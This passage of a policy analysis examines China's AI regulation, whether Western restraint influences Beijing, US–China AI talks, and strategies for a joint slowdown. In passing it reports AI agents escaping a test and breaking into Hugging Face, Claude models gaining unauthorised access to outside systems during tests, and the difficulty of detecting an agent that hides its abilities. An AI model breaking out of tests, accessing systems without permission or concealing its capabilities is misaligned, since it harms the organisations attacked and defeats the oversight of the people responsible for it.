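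Warnings in the party's own publications have also grown stronger. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a July commentary on the website of the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, used the Hugging Face attack to argue that losing control of AI was a real risk. It blamed the attack partly on America's light regulation. In November, an essay in the journal itself, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), went further. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version with the same warning eleven days later.

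The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now take this danger seriously in public, but weaker evidence that they will restrain their own companies, because its subject is international governance and much of it criticises countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Beijing also gives up nothing by criticising American companies for losing control of their models.

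A year earlier, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, was less worried. Its safety report accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China. The report came out before the Hugging Face attack, so CAICT may have changed its view since.

### Will China pass an AI law?

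China still has no national law on AI. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. He also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures do not.

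Strict new rules may not come soon. In May 2024 the government's annual plan already listed an AI law as "under preparation", and two months later an official in the legislature said that lawmakers would move gradually and rely on existing rules where they could. Wang gave no date and no thresholds for dangerous abilities. Chinese scholars have written several model laws, but none is binding.

### The cycle of control and growth

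Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders loosen control when they think China is behind in technology and tighten it when they think China is strong. A weak economy also favors looser control, since a government worried about jobs is less willing to burden its companies.

| Period | China's position | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with growth around 6.5% a year | Invested heavily and made few rules |
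| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident in its AI, with growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Punished large technology companies and regulated algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Surprised by ChatGPT, with growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softened its rules on generative AI and delayed an AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek-R1, but with a weak economy | Tightened some controls while approving chatbots faster |

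In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures that would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs. No developer of a large language model could have done that. Scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version, published three months later, adopted many of their suggestions. It had also gained a second signatory, the planning agency, which cares more about growth than the CAC does.

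A Chinese legal scholar summed up the mood in an article title that Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Some American politicians make much the same argument about the United States, because they fear that regulation will help China.

The evidence for the cycle is suggestive but covers only four periods. In the first three, technological confidence and economic growth mostly moved together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. Since early 2025 they have diverged, and policy has been mixed. New approvals have sped up even though Chinese developers look stronger than ever, the opposite of what the simplest version of the theory predicts.

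Singer and Sheehan suggest that approvals have become faster because regulators are more confident that companies can control what their models say, and because a chatbot that gives one person a forbidden answer about Tiananmen is less threatening than a social media post that millions of people share. On this view, the CAC has relaxed because it is getting what it wants, so faster approvals don't necessarily mean that it would be lenient about a danger it took seriously.

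If the cycle holds, a Chinese lead would probably bring tighter rules rather than the unrestrained development that Western critics fear. But past crackdowns concerned information, market power and the party's authority, so a more confident government might well require stricter censorship before it required tests for loss of control.

### Do the rules slow Chinese developers down?

Registration causes some delay. A company needs two levels of approval before it can launch, and it has to keep rewriting its test questions afterwards. In early 2023, while the rules were still unsettled, Baidu offered its Ernie chatbot by invitation only. CAC teams also audit companies to check that models respond properly to politically sensitive questions, which takes up staff time.

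These costs probably have little effect on the race at the frontier. They arise mainly when a developer turns a finished model into a product for Chinese users, and the developer can train its next model while it waits. More than a thousand services have passed, so a serious company must be able to complete the process. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. A shortage of chips explains Chinese companies' remaining gap much better than the CAC's question bank does.

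The state's power to stop a company matters more. In 2020 regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. They also destroyed most of China's private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

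This history shows that the Chinese government could make Chinese developers slow down, probably faster than the American government could restrain its own companies. That undermines one part of the argument against Western restraint, the claim that nobody could. But there is no evidence that the Chinese government wants to. No Chinese regulator is known to have stopped a company from training or releasing a model because it might be used in a cyberattack or act outside human control.

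The Chinese authorities have used their power over AI companies for other purposes. After R1's release, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told recruiters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These actions amount to security measures, and they are harsher than anything an American company could easily impose on its employees.

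### What binds American developers?

American regulation is almost the reverse of China's. Developers don't need approval to launch a chatbot, and the government can't make them test the chatbot's political opinions. But California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, deals directly with catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and assess the risks of models they use internally. It lets the companies set their own risk thresholds and doesn't let California block a model.

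*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China should adopt binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, partly because a disaster would hurt Chinese people too. None of the Chinese rules described above is nearly as strong as SB 53 on severe risks, although China's rules on what a chatbot may say are much stricter.

| Kind of commitment | What the Chinese state requires | What American authorities require |
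|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Tests of public services before launch, mainly for content and harm to users | A published framework for catastrophic risks, under California law |
| Holding back | Approval before a public launch, but no limit based on dangerous abilities | No general approval, though federal officials have delayed particular models |
| Security measures | Reported limits on some AI staff's travel, and proposed export controls on models | Disclosure under California law of how developers protect unreleased weights |

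Chinese regulation therefore restrains chatbots and their content. It places almost no restraint on developers over severe risks, for which they have guidance but very few binding requirements. It also does almost nothing to make them hold back a model, since the approval system has no rule for refusing one that is too dangerous.

Beijing could quickly add tests for hacking, biological weapons and deception without waiting for a comprehensive AI law. Regulators already get access to models before launch, and developers already have to test them against a standard that TC260 can revise. The new tests would still miss models that companies never offer to the public. Regulators would also need staff who can judge whether an agent is hiding its abilities, which is harder than checking its answers on political topics such as Taiwan.

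## Does Western restraint influence China?

Western safety work has influenced what Chinese scientists study, what Chinese companies sign and how China takes part in international talks. There is little sign so far that Western restraint has led a Chinese developer to slow down. When American executives called for slower progress in September 2026, Chinese officials and state media mostly saw this as an attempt to keep China behind. The two governments have since agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not agreed to develop AI more slowly.

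### How restraint could spread

Chinese developers could copy the safety methods that Western developers publish, and foreign customers could demand the same precautions from Chinese suppliers. Western restraint could also persuade Beijing that American fears are sincere. Negotiators could base a treaty on rules that companies have already tried.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies copy some Western safety commitments. The Chinese industry commitments borrowed parts of the Seoul text that would do little to slow a company down, but left out the promise to shelve unsafe models, which would hold a company back. A Western company can also publish a testing method without slowing its own development, so the copying is a better argument for openness about safety than for slowing down.

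Customers have so far put little visible pressure on Chinese developers to strengthen safeguards. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of the platform's downloads, ahead of American ones. It adds that American start-ups and some larger firms chose Chinese models for their cost and performance. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in showing strong demand, but if the figures are right, many customers already accept the safeguards on offer or add their own. Customers might ask for more safeguards where the law supports them, as in the EU, where the AI Act also applies to Chinese providers.

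The value of restraint as a signal depends on whether an insincere company would do the same thing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company's fears are sincere. If 60% of sincere companies would call for a slowdown, and so would 40% of companies that only wanted to hold back competitors, then hearing such a call should raise Beijing's estimate to just 27%. Now suppose that 60% of sincere companies would give up a large part of their lead, but only 5% of insincere ones would. If a company actually did that, Beijing's estimate should rise to 75%. (All these percentages are invented.)

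By this standard, Amodei's September proposal was a weak signal. He wanted American companies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, and a company that cared only about that lead might propose the same.

The US and Chinese governments already plan to discuss practices that companies developed voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Western developers have run such tests for several years.

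A treaty about speed would have much less to build on. Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the industry has not agreed what a slower pace means. It could mean limiting what models can do, how much compute a company spends on research, or how it divides its resources between selling current models and building new ones. By trying these limits domestically, American companies could find out which ones outsiders can check. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a small experiment of this kind.

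### How China got its own safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, is the clearest case of a Western idea being adopted in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

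- **Late 2010s:** A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI.
- **May 2023:** Leading Chinese academics and business figures signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **November 2023:** Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, despite objections. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes there.
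- **June 2024:** At a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute.
- **Later in 2024:** Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some set up websites that claimed to represent China's institute.
- **February 2025:** The association made its debut at an event alongside the Paris summit.

Its best-known supporters include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

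At the launch, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. A month earlier, France and India had announced their own institutes without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders took up Britain's original concern as other countries were dropping it, so they weren't just following the latest trend abroad.

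The Chinese association is much weaker than the British institute it resembles. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association is a network of existing organisations, and in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget. It didn't test models itself, though some of its members did. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to get China a place in international discussions.

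This history is good evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between countries without a treaty. It is weaker evidence for the influence of restraint, because none of it required a Western company to delay a model. The decisive steps were Britain's invitation and the example of two governments setting up institutes. Excluding Chinese organisations can also stop ideas from spreading this way. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association, is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. Singer and colleagues warn that this could make contact harder.

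They also suggest that Chinese leaders may worry more about dangers in Chinese models than about those in American models that few people in China can use. Leicht and Singer similarly expect that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, evidence of danger will persuade Beijing more than an example of restraint. Western developers can supply some of that evidence by reporting their own accidents in enough detail for Chinese developers to look for the same behaviour. The Chinese standards committee TC260 seems to have already drawn on such reports in its September 2026 framework.

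### How China reacted to the call for pacing

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Leicht and Singer took his reply as Beijing rejecting a slowdown, but the words that the Global Times quoted contain no opinion on the pace of AI development. They show that Beijing resented Amodei's description of China, but they are weaker evidence that it would refuse a slowdown on other terms.

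Articles in the Global Times that week went further. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that countries should not use AI governance to lock in existing advantages. But Chen accepted that the dangers were real, recounting four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and argued that winning the race would not protect anyone from such risks.

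Four days later, Global Times published what it called an investigation of the executives' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said they wanted to "embed their advantage into the industry's rules". Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that established companies can afford extra tests and audits more easily than newcomers. The article also quoted an American with the same suspicion. David Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, had called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

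The newspaper's main evidence was that Anthropic's actions didn't match its words. Anthropic was preparing to sell $100 billion of shares, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of the plan. The company had also promised to pay Amazon more than $100 billion for computing over ten years, and it had not slowed its own work.

The spending is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company can use compute to serve customers or study safety while it improves its models more slowly. The last point was stronger but is now out of date, because Amodei announced Anthropic's first delays about ten weeks after the article. The delays are more convincing than the essay because Anthropic could lose customers over them. A determined sceptic could still dismiss the delays by drawing on Zhang's earlier suggestion that talk of a slowdown would let Anthropic present weak revenue growth as responsible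 leadership.

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* covers a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, about being caught in the race. American employees made a similar complaint in their July statement. One researcher's post is little evidence of what DeepSeek's managers or the Chinese government would accept, but it suggests that an appeal for joint restraint could find some support inside Chinese companies.

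### Do export controls undercut the appeal?

Demands for export controls undercut appeals for a joint slowdown because they allow Beijing to see safety as a pretext. In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower progress, eventually in China too, but also for chip controls that would keep democracies ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to stop catching up. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, told the Global Times that the demands exposed a desire to preserve America's advantage.

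Some American supporters of a deal accept part of this objection. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

Anthropic answers that the controls make American restraint politically possible, because without them, politicians who already fear a Chinese victory would be even less likely to allow a slowdown. But American politicians want a guarantee that the United States will stay ahead, and Beijing is unlikely to sign an agreement that contains one.

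The chip controls have done less damage to talks about safety than to the prospects for a joint slowdown. Three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that big disagreements over chips remained. Beijing has a reason to keep talking because it benefits from being warned about a runaway American model, whatever happens to its chip supply. A joint slowdown would require China to give up some of its chance of catching up, and the controls make that harder to accept.

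### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US-China talks on AI did not begin as a response to Western restraint. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face and four months before Amodei's call for pacing. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

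Later that month Xi spent three days in Washington. The White House and the Chinese government then announced almost identical plans, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The United States and China did not agree to slow AI development. Two weeks before the summit, the Center for American Progress had urged them to discuss doing so in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but neither government mentioned pacing in its published passages on AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of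 talking* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead. Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the American government and retaliated. A prompt warning that the agents had escaped from a test would have given them another explanation, and perhaps technical details to help them stop the intrusion.

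But a government can pass on only what a developer has noticed. OpenAI began to investigate only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. The channel therefore works better if companies monitor their own models well, which is one way a Western safety measure would help China directly. It was also unclear in mid-November how the channel would operate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

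Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to use it to exchange methods for testing models and to prevent misunderstandings. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, includes Xi's general appeal for human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders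 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a deal on basic safety rules, which neither of the other accounts mentions.

If the military agreement holds, it extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Both agreements cover how armed forces use AI, so they do not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it.

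Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have made the most progress on measures that leave both countries free to race each other in developing AI, such as warnings, exchanges about testing and human control of weapons.

### Three ways to seek a joint slowdown

Supporters of a joint slowdown disagree about how to achieve one. American companies or the US government could act first and invite China to follow, promise restraint only if China matches it, or use pressure to get a deal. The best approach depends on what the Chinese government wants.

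This table gives invented scores for how much Beijing might value each outcome, where higher is better. The middle column shows the scores if Beijing mainly fears losing control of AI, and the last column shows them if it mainly wants to take the lead.

| | China slows down | China races, and mainly fears losing control | China races, and mainly wants the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The US slows down** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
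| **The US races** | −2 | 1 | 1 |

In every version, Beijing prefers both sides slowing down (3) to both racing (1), and its worst outcome is slowing down alone (−2). If Beijing didn't prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, no promise of American restraint would persuade it to slow down.

### Acting first

The case for the United States slowing down first depends on Beijing sharing the fear of losing control of AI and hesitating mainly because it distrusts the United States. Under the scores in the middle column, Beijing then does better by following an American slowdown (a score of 3) than by racing on (2). If Beijing mainly wants the lead, it races on, which scores 4.

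Acting first is the quickest strategy because a company doesn't need to verify anything in China before it starts. But it needs to show Beijing that it has slowed down. METR's staff inside Anthropic could confirm the slowdown to the American public, but Chinese officials may not trust an American nonprofit, and no Chinese evaluator is known to have similar access. The United States would also have to be ready to speed up again before China caught up.

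This strategy fails if Beijing uses the months it gains and offers nothing in return. A six-week delay at one company would test Beijing's response without giving up much time, whereas a year-long halt by every American company would give up a lot.

Western restraint is more likely to fail because Beijing doesn't notice it or doesn't believe it. If only Anthropic slows down, Chinese officials still see OpenAI, Google and the US government racing. Leicht similarly argues about safety that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to join.

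### Promising restraint only if China matches it

A conditional promise to slow down relies less on Beijing's goodwill than an unconditional one. If the United States will slow down only when China does, China can no longer race while the United States waits. It must choose between both countries slowing down (a payoff of 3) and both racing (a payoff of 1), so even a Chinese government that mainly wants the lead should agree to slow down, provided it can't cheat.

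Cheating is the main weakness of this strategy. Suppose the deal lasts two years and each side receives its score every month. If Beijing keeps the deal, it gets 3 × 24, or 72. If it races in secret for *m* months until inspectors catch it, and both sides race after that, it gets 4*m* + (24 − *m*), or 24 + 3*m*. Beijing then comes out ahead by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months, so inspectors could deter a violation without catching it immediately. They would have less time if a secret advantage could become permanent, for instance if the cheater's AI started to build its own successors.

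Each side would need to check the other's large training runs, research and unreleased models. That is far more access than anyone has today, and Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent". Leicht writes that embedded evaluators, government agencies or competitors inspecting one another could do the checking. Either government could object to any of these, since an inspector who can see a company's research could also steal it.

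A conditional promise can also fail without any cheating, because each side may wait for the other to begin. It requires nothing of the side that makes it until somebody meets the condition, so it does little to persuade a suspicious rival. The conditions can be strict: under Anthropic's policy, a single careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release the company from its promises to delay.

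Beijing would also have reason to doubt that the United States could keep its side of a deal. Chinese regulators could probably make their companies slow down, but in the United States some companies favour pacing while the president opposes a general slowdown. Leicht notes that competition law might also stop these companies from coordinating. A conditional offer from Amodei or Altman without US government backing is therefore much weaker than one from Trump would be.

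### Using pressure to obtain a deal

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both it and China. Their strategy assumes that Beijing won't accept second place voluntarily, but will agree to a mutual slowdown if refusing would hurt China enough.

Suppose American pressure lowers China's score in the table by two points whenever China races. If the United States slows down, a China that wants the lead now gets 2 from racing and 3 from slowing down, so it does better to slow down. If the United States keeps racing, China gets −1 from racing and −2 from slowing down, so it keeps racing despite the pressure. With these scores, pressure can produce a deal in which both countries slow down, but it can't make China slow down while the United States races.

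To know whether China was keeping the deal, the United States would need the same inspections as under a conditional promise. It would also have to convince Beijing that it would lift the pressure if China complied.

Beijing could respond with its own pressure. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. The restrictions cut the supply to the United States and other countries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). If the two countries kept retaliating, they could lose the incident channel without achieving a slowdown.

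The most obvious threat the United States can make is to restrict chips, but that threat may weaken with time. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the United States still has leverage, though each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips.

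Pressure would also seem to confirm the Global Times's existing claim that Americans use safety to hold China back. The United States could best answer that claim by offering to slow down at the same time as China and to ease its controls as inspectors confirmed that China was slowing down. The Trump administration has offered neither. It has tightened the controls to protect the American lead, and as long as it would keep them whatever China did, they give Beijing no reason to slow down.
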